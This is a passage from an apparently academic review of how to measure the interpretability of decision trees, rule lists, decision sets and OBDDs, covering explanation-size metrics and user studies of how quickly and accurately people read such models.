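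One study compared nine rule learners on 32 datasets. Its learner for decision sets, with rule selection, had the lowest prediction-explanation size on 29 of them, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the study's learner for decision lists. For one patient in a dermatology dataset, the list needed 10 conditions from seven rules. The set needed 12 conditions from two rules with aggregation, and three conditions from one rule with selection.

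However, the comparison counts different things for lists and sets. Picking the applicable rule with the highest quality gives the same prediction as sorting the rules by quality and taking the first that applies. A decision set with rule selection is therefore equivalent to a decision list, and if Otero and Freitas scored it as a list, they would also count the conditions in all the higher-quality rules. A computer could print an explanation with only three conditions for the dermatology patient, but a person with only the rules on paper would have to read more to find it.

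A low score can also mean that the model makes many predictions without checking any conditions. On the "thoracic" dataset, an implementation of RIPPER had the lowest prediction-explanation size, 0.40. Each prediction uses a whole number of conditions, so with an average of 0.40, at least 60% of the predictions must have used none.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, define a similar measure, **explanation size**, and handle decision sets differently. If all the applicable rules agree, they take the average length of those rules, since any one of them would explain the prediction. If the rules disagree, they add together the averages for the conflicting classes. If no rule applies, they count the whole set. For a list, they count every literal down to the deciding rule, plus 1 for the class. They then compared lists and sets that fit the training data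 perfectly, and sparse versions that may make some mistakes:

| Model | Average size | Average explanation size |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect decision lists | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Perfect decision sets | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Sparse decision lists | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Sparse decision sets | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The perfect lists are less than half the size of the perfect sets, but explaining a prediction from them takes about twice as many literals. Someone who chose by total size would therefore pick the model with longer explanations. The sparse models reverse this result, which Yu and colleagues found surprising. But in their system, a list with a single one-literal rule and a default already has size 3. The sparse lists have an average size of 2.4, so many of them must have given every applicant the same prediction. The averages also cover only the problems that each learner solved in time, so the rows do not all describe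 the same data.

**CREP**, short for "Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability", comes from *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024). It weights the conditions by how often people would need them:

CREP = Σ over rules [ (number of conditions) × (share of training cases that the rule covers) ]

In a decision list, the conditions add up from the top down to the rule that applies. In a decision set, each rule's conditions are counted separately, but the default counts the conditions of every rule, because all of them have to fail. CREP is 2.8 for the customer list in its original order and 5.2 in reverse. CREP also ranks the models differently from total size for the earlier loan policy, which approves anyone with two of a job, savings and a guarantor. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, CREP is 2.5 for the tree,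 4.0 for the list and 4.5 for the decision set, although the decision set has a smaller total size than the list (7 against 9).

The 2024 paper found a similar reversal on real data. RuleCOSI+, a program that condenses many trees into one decision list, produced the fewest rules on many of the ten datasets but had a higher CREP than other methods. The paper's evidence that CREP reflects interpretability is its agreement with the authors' own impressions of the rules for two datasets. The authors did not test it on other readers.

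Trees need a different refinement, because one path can test the same numeric feature several times. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) calls the number of distinct features on a path its **explanation size**. A path that tests whether age is at least 30, below 50 and below 40 has a depth of 3 but an explanation size of 1, because the three tests together mean "aged 30 to 39". With binary features, the two measures are equal.

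The SER-DT learner favours features already on the path. When it compares possible splits, it multiplies the impurity score of a split on such a feature by 0.97. Lower impurity is better, so SER-DT reuses a feature when the options are nearly equal. On 20 datasets, with depth limited to 6, its trees had an average explanation size of 2.93 and an accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 3.97 and 82.2% for CART, a standard tree learner. On a dataset about credit card defaults, the average explanation size fell from 4.29 features to 1.45 with practically the same accuracy.

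Fewer features do not necessarily mean fewer tests. Souza and colleagues proved that a tree with the smallest possible worst-case explanation size need not be deeper than log₂ *n* plus twice the minimum depth, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and a minimum depth of 4, that limit is almost 18. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found that paths in learned trees often contain more tests than a sufficient reason needs, so the explanation may also be longer than necessary.

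### An experiment on counting operations

None of these measures can compare a tree with a model that does arithmetic. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried to find one that could, and tested it on people. They counted the **runtime operations** a computer performs to make a prediction. At each test in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch. Reaching the leaf adds two more operations, so a path with *d* tests takes 3*d* + 2 operations, which is 17 at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10. Within trees, the count therefore ranks cases exactly as path length does, but it can also be used for models that multiply and add.

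The researchers recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education, and paid them $3.50 each. Every participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Participants saw the tree as a diagram, and for the other two they filled in worksheets that led them through the arithmetic. The data were artificial and the features had names like "a" and "b", so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of a subject.

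Participants first worked out the model's prediction for one case. The researchers then changed one feature and asked for the new prediction, without providing blanks for a fresh calculation. They balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time on each question. Their analysis covers the 930 people who answered a simple addition correctly and confirmed that they had fully tried. The table shows the share who answered correctly:

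| Model | Original case | Changed case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with trees, but 23% still got the original case wrong, even though they only had to follow a path to a leaf. For the neural network, answers about the changed case were not significantly better than guessing.

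Participants took longer on cases with more operations. The abstract also reports that accuracy fell as operations increased, but the detailed results show a clear decline only for trees. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges of operation counts that did not overlap, so if people did worse on the neural networks, the cause could have been the number of operations or the type of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than 100 operations, but only neural networks required that many in their study.

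The result for trees supports using path length to measure how much work it takes to simulate a tree. It is weaker evidence that path length matters more than total size, because the analysis pools cases from trees trained on different datasets and does not separate the effect of a long path from that of a large tree. A survey that Souza and colleagues cite also supports path length, since it found question depth to be the most important property of a tree. Slack and colleagues did not test lists, decision sets or OBDDs, so their study does not show how much effort readers spend in practice on rejecting earlier rules.

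### Rare cases and the model as a whole

How much someone must read to classify one case matters more to some readers than to others. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, argue that a person subject to a decision does not care about variables that had no part in it. For example, an applicant refused a loan has little use for rules that apply only to other people. The paper builds on the Sparse Explanation Value, a count of how many features must change for the prediction to switch, which was introduced in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024).

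The total number of literals is useful to an auditor. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) defends it as a measure of the effort an expert needs to inspect a model. Averages per case can hide almost all of that effort. Suppose the lender narrows the guarantor rule in the original customer list, without lengthening it, and adds a rule with ten literals just above the default. The new rule decides one case in 1,000, taken from the group of new applicants with a guarantor. The size of the list rises from 10 to 21, but the average number of literals per case rises only from 2.8 to 2.81. If the new rule discriminates against a small group of people, an auditor would need to read it.

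*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) prefers average path length to node count because node count might penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and needs complicated logic only for a few outliers. That is a good reason if the aim is to classify many cases by hand, but a doctor may most need to check the logic when a patient is unusual.

The averages also depend on the expected mix of cases. If the lender opens a branch where 70% of applicants are new and have a guarantor, and 10% are customers without arrears, people must read 5.2 literals on average in the original list and 2.8 in the reversed list, although neither list has changed. CREP uses case frequencies from the training data, and prediction-explanation size uses those from the test data. Either set of frequencies can differ from that of the cases people later look up.

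People who ask for explanations are unlikely to be a random sample of applicants either, since refused applicants have more reason to ask. In both customer lists, every actual refusal comes from the middle rule, after four literals. The two lists therefore take the same amount of reading for these applicants, although the averages over all applicants are 2.8 and 5.2. Souza and colleagues allow for this in SER-DT by letting the user give more weight to cases from a class that interests them, but someone has to choose the weights before the program learns the tree.

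## Do people read smaller trees and rule models faster and more accurately?

People usually answer questions about a smaller tree or rule model faster, and they rate it as easier. The evidence that they also make fewer mistakes is weaker. In the experiments that varied several properties separately, questions that led deep into the model, questions that contained a negation, and newly defined concepts all slowed readers more than the number of leaves or rules did.

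### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested 51 business students who had never used such models. The students saw credit-scoring models as decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions test weighted sums of features. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident in their answers with decision tables than with the other formats, and all three differences were significant. They also voted decision tables the easiest to use.

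As a decision table, the lender's policy of approving anyone with two of a job, savings and a guarantor looks like this:

| Job | Savings | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | – | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | – | refuse |

The table has one row for each of the tree's six leaves, and each row lists the tests on the path to that leaf. The table and the tree are therefore the same size when measured by number of leaves, so any difference in how fast people read them must have another cause.

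Later papers disagree about what Huysmans and colleagues found on size, and the study's own abstract reports only the comparison between formats. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) give the most specific account in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, reporting that students answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. This account is probably right because it covers every measure Huysmans and colleagues took, but it omits the range of sizes and how much worse the students did. Papers also disagree about Allahyari and Lavesson's 2011 study of preferences. Some cite it for the finding that people understand larger models less well, and others for the opposite.

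Tables don't always beat trees either. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* describes a Slovenian experiment with DEX, a program for building expert systems, that compared decision trees with tables of rules, three-dimensional graphs and lists of regression weights. The trees had a marked advantage in people's ratings, and how well people understood them varied little with the subject matter or type of information.

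### Ninety-eight questions about small trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) compared only trees and varied one property at a time, whereas a comparison between formats changes many things at once. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, using features like whether the animal has a backbone. They had 3 to 11 leaves, 4 to 20 nodes and a depth of 2 to 7. Some were binary, while others had tests with three or four branches.

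The participants were data-mining researchers, other university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. Sixty-nine people did the classification task and 52 of them completed the whole survey. Four of its six tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | Questions | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 30 | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Explain which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to get a different class | 18 | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
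| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 23 | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 8 | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The other 19 questions asked for opinions about whole trees.

Question depth affected performance most. It is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer the question. In the loan tree, a question about an applicant with a job and savings has a depth of 2, while the question about Ana, who has a job and a guarantor but no savings, has a depth of 3. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions of different depths while keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per test the same. In the classification task, people took significantly longer to answer deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated them as harder in 16 of 18.

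Additional leaves also slowed people down and made questions seem harder, but only when the question was not trivial. If the answer was close to the root, the rest of the tree hardly mattered, as one would expect if readers follow a single path and ignore everything else. The difference between the two effects was smaller when people had to check statements or find unusual properties, because those tasks require reading more than one path.

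The times for the explanation task are a less reliable measure of the effect of depth because participants had to click once for each level of question depth, while the other tasks needed a single click. Deeper questions would have taken longer even if they required no more thought.

Neither depth nor the number of leaves had much effect on accuracy. In the classification task almost everybody was right almost every time, and Piltaver and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to chance. In the other three tasks accuracy fell as question depth increased, but not significantly. The trees may have been too easy for these readers. Slack and colleagues' online participants made far more mistakes with trees whose features had meaningless names. Experience also affected accuracy in the animal survey, where data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%, although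 both groups saw the same trees.

People took longer to check statements in the questions that contained a negation, rated them as harder and made more mistakes on them. This effect was greater than that of more depth, leaves or branches. The size formulas do not distinguish negated conditions from others, because "savings = 0" and "savings = 1" both count as one literal. Piltaver and colleagues advise against negated statements in models, which is a reasonable extension of the result, but they tested negation only in the questions, not in the trees. If the advice is right, it also counts against decision lists, because every "else" means that all the earlier conditions are false.

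### Why a correlation of 0.97 does not extend to large trees

The best-known evidence for counting leaves comes from the same survey. Participants rated 11 trees, with 3 to 10 leaves, on a five-level scale from "very easy to comprehend" to "very difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues averaged the ratings for each tree and correlated the averages with several measures of size:

| Measure | Correlation with average rating |
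|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Branches per test | 0.17 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages lie exactly on a straight line, so at 0.97 the number of leaves predicts almost perfectly which of these trees people found harder. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that the number of leaves is a valid measure for trees of modest complexity, but warn against generalising to larger ones.

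One reason for their caution is that almost any steadily rising curve looks nearly straight over a short range. Suppose difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of the number of leaves, so that each additional leaf adds less difficulty than the one before. For eight trees with 3 to 10 leaves, one of each size, the correlation between the number of leaves and its logarithm is 0.99. If difficulty is instead proportional to the square of the number of leaves, so that each additional leaf adds more, the correlation is also 0.99. We therefore can't use ratings of small trees to determine which assumption is right, although the two give very different predictions for large trees. A tree with 100 leaves would be twice as difficult as a tree with 10 leaves under the first assumption, and a hundred times as difficult under the second.

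Another reason is that the properties of small trees, such as depth and number of leaves, tend to change together. A binary tree with 3 leaves always has a depth of 2, and one with 10 leaves has a depth of at least 4. A reader who disliked only long paths would therefore tend to give worse ratings to trees with more leaves. Among large trees with the same number of leaves, depth can vary much more.

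Some of the participants' direct comparisons separate the effect of the number of leaves from that of depth. When participants compared two trees with 9 leaves each, one with a depth of 2 and the other with a depth of 4, 35% saw no difference, and those with a clear preference were evenly divided. When they compared a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10, over 90% found the smaller tree more comprehensible. These answers suggest that the number of leaves affects people's impressions of a small tree, independently of its depth.

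The correlation is 0.97 for leaves and 0.88 for nodes, but the gap comes entirely from the trees with three or four branches per test. The number of leaves in a binary tree determines the number of nodes, so the two correlations would be identical if every tree were binary. A tree with nine leaves has 17 nodes if every test has two branches and 13 if every test has three. The participants did not agree that having fewer nodes helped. When they compared a nine-leaf tree with three-way tests to its binary version, 42% saw little or no difference, and the rest were divided equally between the two. The survey gives no reason to prefer leaves over nodes for the binary features used in most of this literature.

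The ratings also measure something other than performance. Question depth had the greatest effect on how people did in the tasks, but it could not affect the ratings, because a person who rates a whole tree has no particular question to answer. Piltaver and colleagues tried to bring the two together with new measures that depend on the paths:

c₁ = Σ over leaves [ weight × depth of the leaf ]

c₂ = Σ over leaves [ weight × sum of the branches at each test on the path to the leaf ]

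The loan tree has two leaves at depth 2 and four at depth 3, so with all weights equal to 1, c₁ is 4 + 12 = 16. Each test has two branches, so c₂ is 32. The correlation with the ratings was 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂, and the latter rose to 0.94 when each leaf was weighted by the share of animals that reached it. Counting leaves predicted the ratings better than any of these versions, but c₁ and c₂ let whoever builds the model give more weight to common or important cases, which a leaf count treats like any others.

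### Longer models, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, ran a similar study on decision sets. The rules were about the preferences of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recommended food in one version and medicine in the other. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. Both sides of a rule could combine several terms with AND and OR, which makes these rules more complicated than "IF job = 1 AND savings = 1 THEN approve".

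Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they worked out a recommendation that fitted the rules. In the verification task, they checked someone else's recommendation. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether that recommendation was right.

The researchers varied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments:

- **Length.** The decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each recommendation had two or five terms.
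- **New concepts.** The rules used one, three or five intermediate concepts, which the researchers call cognitive chunks. An explicit concept had a name and a definition on its own line, and an implicit one was written out in full wherever a rule needed it.
- **Repeated terms.** The facts about the alien each appeared two, three, four or five times in the rules.

In the loan example, an explicit concept would be a line that defines "safe" as "job = 1 AND savings = 1", followed by rules that refer to "safe". If the concept were implicit, there would be no such line and the rules would repeat both literals.

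Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments, one for each combination of type of complexity and subject matter. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. This left 367 of the 900, so the results describe people who could already follow rules of this kind.

The table shows the estimated effect of going from the lowest to the highest level in each experiment, which is the researchers' estimate for one step multiplied by the number of steps. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 5, where 5 is hardest. The food version comes first and the medicine version second.

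| Change | Additional seconds | Additional difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | 8.1 / 9.4 | 0.39 / 0.40 |
| From 2 to 5 terms in each recommendation | 4.7 / 7.1 | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| From 1 to 5 new concepts | 23.5 / 24.2 | 1.02 / 0.71 |
| Explicit instead of implicit concepts | 7.9 / 13.0 | 0.12 / 0.23 |
| From 2 to 5 appearances of each fact | 2.7 / 5.7 | 0.20 / 0.17 |

New concepts slowed people down most, followed by length. Repeated terms had no statistically significant effect on time in either version, or on ratings. Lage and colleagues point out that researchers have worked to keep the rules of a decision set from overlapping, which amounts to limiting repetition, and suggest focusing on length and new concepts instead.

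According to the text of the study, length had a significant effect on time only in the food version. The results in the longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), suggest that the text swaps the two versions. The researchers corrected for multiple tests, and with the 66 in their tables, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0008 to count as significant. The p-value for the number of lines is 0.003 in the food version and 0.00001 in the medicine version. The estimated effect is similar in both, at about one extra second per line.

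None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they calculated response times from correct answers only. Participants could avoid mistakes on a longer model by spending a few more seconds on it. Someone with a queue of applicants might not take that time, so the experiment does not show that people in a hurry would read longer models as accurately as shorter ones.

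The type of question had a larger effect than the length of the model. In the length experiment, counterfactual questions, which asked what would have changed a decision, took 13.7 seconds longer than simulation questions, which asked people to apply the rules, in the food version and 21 seconds longer in the medicine version. Both differences were larger than the time added by going from 2 lines to 10. The odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a fifth of those for simulation in the food version and a quarter in the medicine version. People therefore need more help with counterfactual questions than with simulation, even when the model is short.

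The ranking of complexities is less general than it looks, partly because of how Lage and colleagues designed the task. Participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, but they only had to scan and reject additional lines. A new concept added about six seconds and a new line about one, and part of that difference reflects how much of the added text participants had to work through. This fits the finding on question depth, where the amount of required reading also mattered more than the size of the whole tree.

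The researchers lengthened the rules' recommendations and did not vary the number of literals in the conditions, because participants could scan the conditions quickly but had to read each recommendation in full. In an ordinary decision set, each rule's outcome is a single class and all the literals are in the conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't test the assumption, common among people who build learners, that a rule with ten literals is much harder to use than one with five.

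Lage and colleagues expected explicit concepts, which are defined once and then referred to by name, to help people. Instead, people were faster when the concepts were written out in full, even though this made the lines longer. The version with fewer literals can also have more lines. For example, if two rules use a concept made of three literals, writing it out takes six literals. Defining it once and using its name twice takes five literals but adds a line, so the version that people read more slowly is smaller when measured in literals and larger when measured in lines.

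A name may help more when it means something to the reader. A loan officer who talks about "safe applicants" every day, for example, might prefer rules that use that name. The alien concepts were arbitrary, and participants had no time to get used to them, whereas Miller's chunks are units that a person already knows. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether their result persists with concepts that are more familiar or that the rules use more often. They cite Schmid and colleagues, who found that intermediate concepts can speed up simulation if people recognise them.

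The additional second per line has a parallel in linear models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as summarised by Lage and colleagues, asked people to simulate linear models that predict housing prices from either two or eight features, and found that people simulated the longer models less accurately. A linear model uses every feature in every prediction, so a person must read and do arithmetic with the whole model for each case. A person simulating a tree may need to read only a small part of it, so this result does not show that a tree with four times as many leaves is harder to simulate.

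### Ordered and unordered rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues recommended decision sets because a reader can understand each rule without considering the ones above it. Lage and colleagues report that the Lakkaraju group's user study supported this. Participants described local decision boundaries (where a model switches from one class to another within some group of cases) faster and more accurately with decision sets than with decision lists. However, the Lakkaraju group's learner also penalises length, so its decision sets may have been shorter than the lists, which another program produced. Unless the sets and lists were about equally long, the comparison can't show that order matters, because the advantage could come from having fewer rules to read.

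*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) comes closer to separating the effect of order from that of length. Seventy undergraduates in a machine learning class took an online quiz for course credit, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each of them saw one model from each of five learning programs, all trained to predict who would default on a credit card, and used each model to classify two people. The recorded time covers both understanding the model and making the two predictions.

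| Program | Order of rules | Average conditions | Average features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS, Wang's own | unordered | 10 | 5 |
| SBRL | ordered | 15 | 10 |
| BRS | unordered | 17 | 8 |
| RIPPER | unordered | 23 | 12 |
| CBA | unordered | 35 | 6 |

Students were most accurate with MARS and BRS and least accurate with SBRL, the only program whose rules Wang presents as a chain of "else if" conditions. They were fastest with MARS, slightly slower with BRS and slower still with SBRL. They took more than twice as long with RIPPER and CBA as with MARS. Wang suggests that the "else if" structure made SBRL's models harder to understand.

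The five programs' models differed in size, and students mostly took longer on models with more conditions. Their accuracy did not follow the same pattern, since they were more accurate with RIPPER's 23 conditions and CBA's 35 than with SBRL's 15. The comparison between SBRL and BRS is the most informative because their models are almost the same size. Students were slower and less accurate with SBRL's ordered models, even though these had slightly fewer conditions.

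That is some evidence that order itself makes rules harder to understand, but SBRL's models also used more features. Wang also limited SBRL's rules to two conditions each, so a list with 15 conditions needs at least eight rules, while BRS could put the same conditions into fewer, longer rules. With 66 students and two cases per model, each program's accuracy is based on 132 answers, and Wang does not report a significance test for the difference. A stronger test would rewrite one decision list as an equivalent decision set of similar length and give the two versions to different people.

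The comparison also shows that a model's measured size depends on what counts as a condition. MARS allows several values in one condition, so a rule for people who live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon and are married or divorced has two conditions. With one value per condition, the same policy takes eight rules with two conditions each, or 16 conditions in total. The students still had to read all six values, so the average of 10 conditions understates how much text a MARS model contains. But grouping the values spares the reader seven near-copies of the same rule, which may partly explain why students read these models so quickly.

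### What layout changes when the size stays the same

A designer can change how a model looks on the page without changing its predictions, so a better layout doesn't reduce accuracy on new cases. Piltaver and colleagues asked their 52 participants to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means the second tree is much more comprehensible. The two trees had the same structure in all but one of the following comparisons. Orange and Weka are data-mining programs that draw trees in different styles.

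| First tree | Second tree | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Drawn by Orange | 2.31 |
| 10 leaves | 4 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningless names | Meaningful names | 1.54 |
| Drawn by Weka | Drawn by Orange | 1.10 |
| Branches in random order | Shallower branches on the left | 0.56 |

Participants thought that drawing a tree instead of printing it as text helped more than cutting it from ten leaves to four. They thought meaningful names helped nearly as much as the smaller size. A measure based only on size would reflect the cut in leaves but not the drawing or the names.

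These are opinions, and the participants had just spent most of the survey working with trees in the Orange style. Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made participants favour that style. They did not time people on the alternative layouts, but they recommend doing so, especially for branch order.

For rules, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) did measure performance. They compared visual alternatives to the usual text list and found that some design choices strongly affected how efficiently people processed the rules, while accuracy barely changed. A related study, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), examined whether it helps to align the features, so that each one always appears in the same place. The loan policy's decision set would then look like this:

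```
job = 1    savings = 1                    approve
job = 1                   guarantor = 1   approve
           savings = 1    guarantor = 1   approve
DEFAULT                                   refuse
```

The size is still 7, but to check the claim that the lender never approves a person without a job, the reader now only has to look down the first column for a gap. The researchers predicted that alignment would affect speed more than any other design choice. They expected little difference in accuracy because they had chosen tasks that test efficiency more than correctness, so small accuracy effects in such studies are weak evidence about harder questions.

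Lage and colleagues also used pilot studies to adjust their layout. Participants seemed to find the rules easier to follow as separate lines than as paragraphs, and colouring the conditions blue and the recommendations orange made the conditions easier to pick out. All 367 participants in the main experiments saw the rules in that form, so the estimate of one additional second per line applies to rules already made easier to scan. The estimate could be higher for the same rules in plain black text.

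## Does node count predict how well people read decision diagrams?

The experiments on trees and rules did not ask people to read OBDDs. In a separate experiment that did, people spent longer on explanations with more nodes. Node count also affected their confidence, but did not predict whether they answered correctly. The participants read the OBDDs as indented text, and there seems to be no published study of how well people read OBDDs drawn as diagrams.

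### OBDDs written as text

Darwiche and Marquis distinguished languages that suit human readers from languages that suit computation, but they did not formally define the first kind. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested the distinction in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*. They recruited 25 people at MIT, whose education ranged from high school to a PhD, and asked each 60 questions.

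The questions were about software agents that drove on a highway, decided how urgently casualties needed treatment, or played chopsticks, a hand game that involves addition. Each question showed a situation and an explanation of when the agent takes a certain action. For example, a car might merge left when there is no vehicle to its left and there is one in front of it or to its right. Participants had to decide whether the agent would take the action in that situation. Some agents behaved badly, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense.

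Booth and colleagues wrote the explanations in eight forms. One was an OR of terms, as in a decision set. Another was an OBDD, and three could negate a whole group of conditions with phrases such as "none of". In their style, the OBDD for the two-out-of-three loan policy would look roughly like this:

```
Approve when one or both of:
  - both of:
      - the applicant has a job
      - one or both of:
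          - the applicant has savings
          - both of:
              - the applicant does not have savings
              - the applicant has a guarantor
  - all of:
      - the applicant does not have a job
      - the applicant has savings
      - the applicant has a guarantor
```

An indented list cannot merge branches, so the guarantor test appears twice, as it does in the tree. The experiment therefore could not show whether merging, the main reason to prefer a diagram to a tree, helps readers.

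The researchers measured size as the number of nodes in a graph of ANDs, ORs and literals. If each distinct literal counts once, the loan explanation above has 10 nodes and the decision set has 7, whereas an engineer would count 6 in the OBDD. "Node count" in this study therefore differs from the number that programs for learning OBDDs minimise.

On average, participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly, took 32.5 seconds per question and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5. The table gives p-values for the main factors. A low p-value means the result would be unlikely if the factor had no effect.

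| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Number of nodes | 0.946 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| OBDD-style branching | 0.347 | 0.025 | 0.404 |
| Negated groups of conditions | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |
| OR of terms | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
| No shared features between parts joined by AND | 0.996 | 0.176 | 0.040 |

The researchers expected people to do best with an OR of terms, the form that other researchers usually assume is readable. Using this form had no significant effect on any of the three measures. When participants were later shown four of the forms, most picked this one or an AND of ORs as the easiest.

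In OBDD-style branching, every OR is a choice between "X and …" and "not X and …". Participants took longer over explanations with this structure, even after the analysis allowed for size, perhaps because they had to process the same condition twice, once in negated form. But the evidence is thin. Booth and colleagues tested six properties of the forms against three measures and counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant. Even if none of the properties mattered, about one of these 18 tests would be expected to be significant by chance. Three were, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.046. The design also implies that each person read only six explanations in OBDD form, all about the well-behaved agents.

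The domain affected all three measures. Seventeen of the 25 participants named chopsticks as the hardest domain, and they also rated its workload highest. Some blamed the arithmetic, and others blamed having to keep track of whose left hand was whose. Checking that a pulse "is not between 40 and 70" also takes a different kind of work from checking that there is a vehicle in front, but each of these conditions counts as one literal in a node count.

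### Phrases such as "none of"

Negated groups of conditions were the only property of the forms that affected accuracy. When interviewers asked which phrases were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of", and only one explicitly mentioned "not both of". Booth and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that "not both of" would cause trouble and "none of" would not, because English has the word "nor" but no word for "not both". Participants kept naming "none of" even after the interviewers stopped offering it as an example, and ten also complained about double negatives.

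The p-value of 0.046 is weak evidence for the effect on accuracy, but the interviews also support it, as does the finding by Piltaver and colleagues that negated questions about trees led to more mistakes. Rewriting a phrase to avoid "none of" may help a reader even if it adds a node or two.

### Why an effect on accuracy could have gone unnoticed

The p-value of 0.946 for node count and accuracy does not show that people read large explanations as accurately as small ones. At 92.6% accuracy, a typical participant got four or five of the 60 questions wrong. The whole experiment produced only about 110 errors, spread over three domains and eight forms. Guessing would also be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

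The main experiment also covered a limited range of sizes, because it included only explanations that people were willing to read. Booth and colleagues had planned to test two longer forms, but participants in pilot studies were "unwilling to engage" with them. One of these forms lists every combination of features for which the answer is yes. For the three-room smoke alarm, it has 37 combinations and 222 literals, compared with six literals in the decision set. Because people can't use an explanation they refuse to read, the pilots are evidence that size matters.

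The p-values that Booth and colleagues report for size do not match the reported degrees of freedom. They compared a statistical model that included size with one that did not, and they report the improvement as a χ² value with eight degrees of freedom. Eight would be right if the model estimated a separate effect for each of nine sizes, but the printed p-values fit one degree of freedom, which means a single straight-line trend. With eight, the p-value for confidence would be about 0.046 instead of below 0.001. The result for time would still be highly significant, and the result for accuracy would still be far from significant.

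The test more likely had one degree of freedom than eight, because the χ² value for accuracy is 0.005, and with eight degrees of freedom chance alone would produce a value of about 8 on average. But if the researchers fitted a straight line, they could have missed a drop in accuracy that occurs only for the longest explanations.

The effect on time is better supported, but size may not be its only cause. Complicated policies tend to need long explanations in every form, so some of the extra time may be due to the complexity of the policy rather than the length of the explanation.

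In a later experiment, accuracy was low enough that an effect of size could have shown. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a logical specification guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and participants saw them as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. Neither size nor format had a significant effect on accuracy, although people made slightly more mistakes with the more complex specifications.

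This study has the reverse problem. Guessing at random would give 33%, so many participants may not have understood even the short specifications, and longer ones could hardly have lowered their scores. Siu and colleagues suggest that stronger factors may have hidden an effect of complexity. One such factor was whether the specification was valid. Participants tended to accept specifications, so they were mostly right about the valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed the robots to lose.

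### Drawn diagrams

Researchers who draw decision diagrams have measured how much space the diagrams save and assumed that readers benefit. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) took rules extracted from neural networks trained on loan data. They turned each set of rules into a decision table and an equivalent diagram whose tests could have more than two branches. On data from a Benelux bank, the diagram had 9 tests and the table had 12, because the diagram could share a part that the table had to repeat. On a German dataset, both had 8.

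Mues, Huysmans and colleagues call diagrams a valuable alternative to tables and argue that both are efficient to consult. For one applicant in the bank's table, the reader needs only four of the seven features, instead of having to reject every original rule. Their argument is about the number of steps, and they did not test it on readers.

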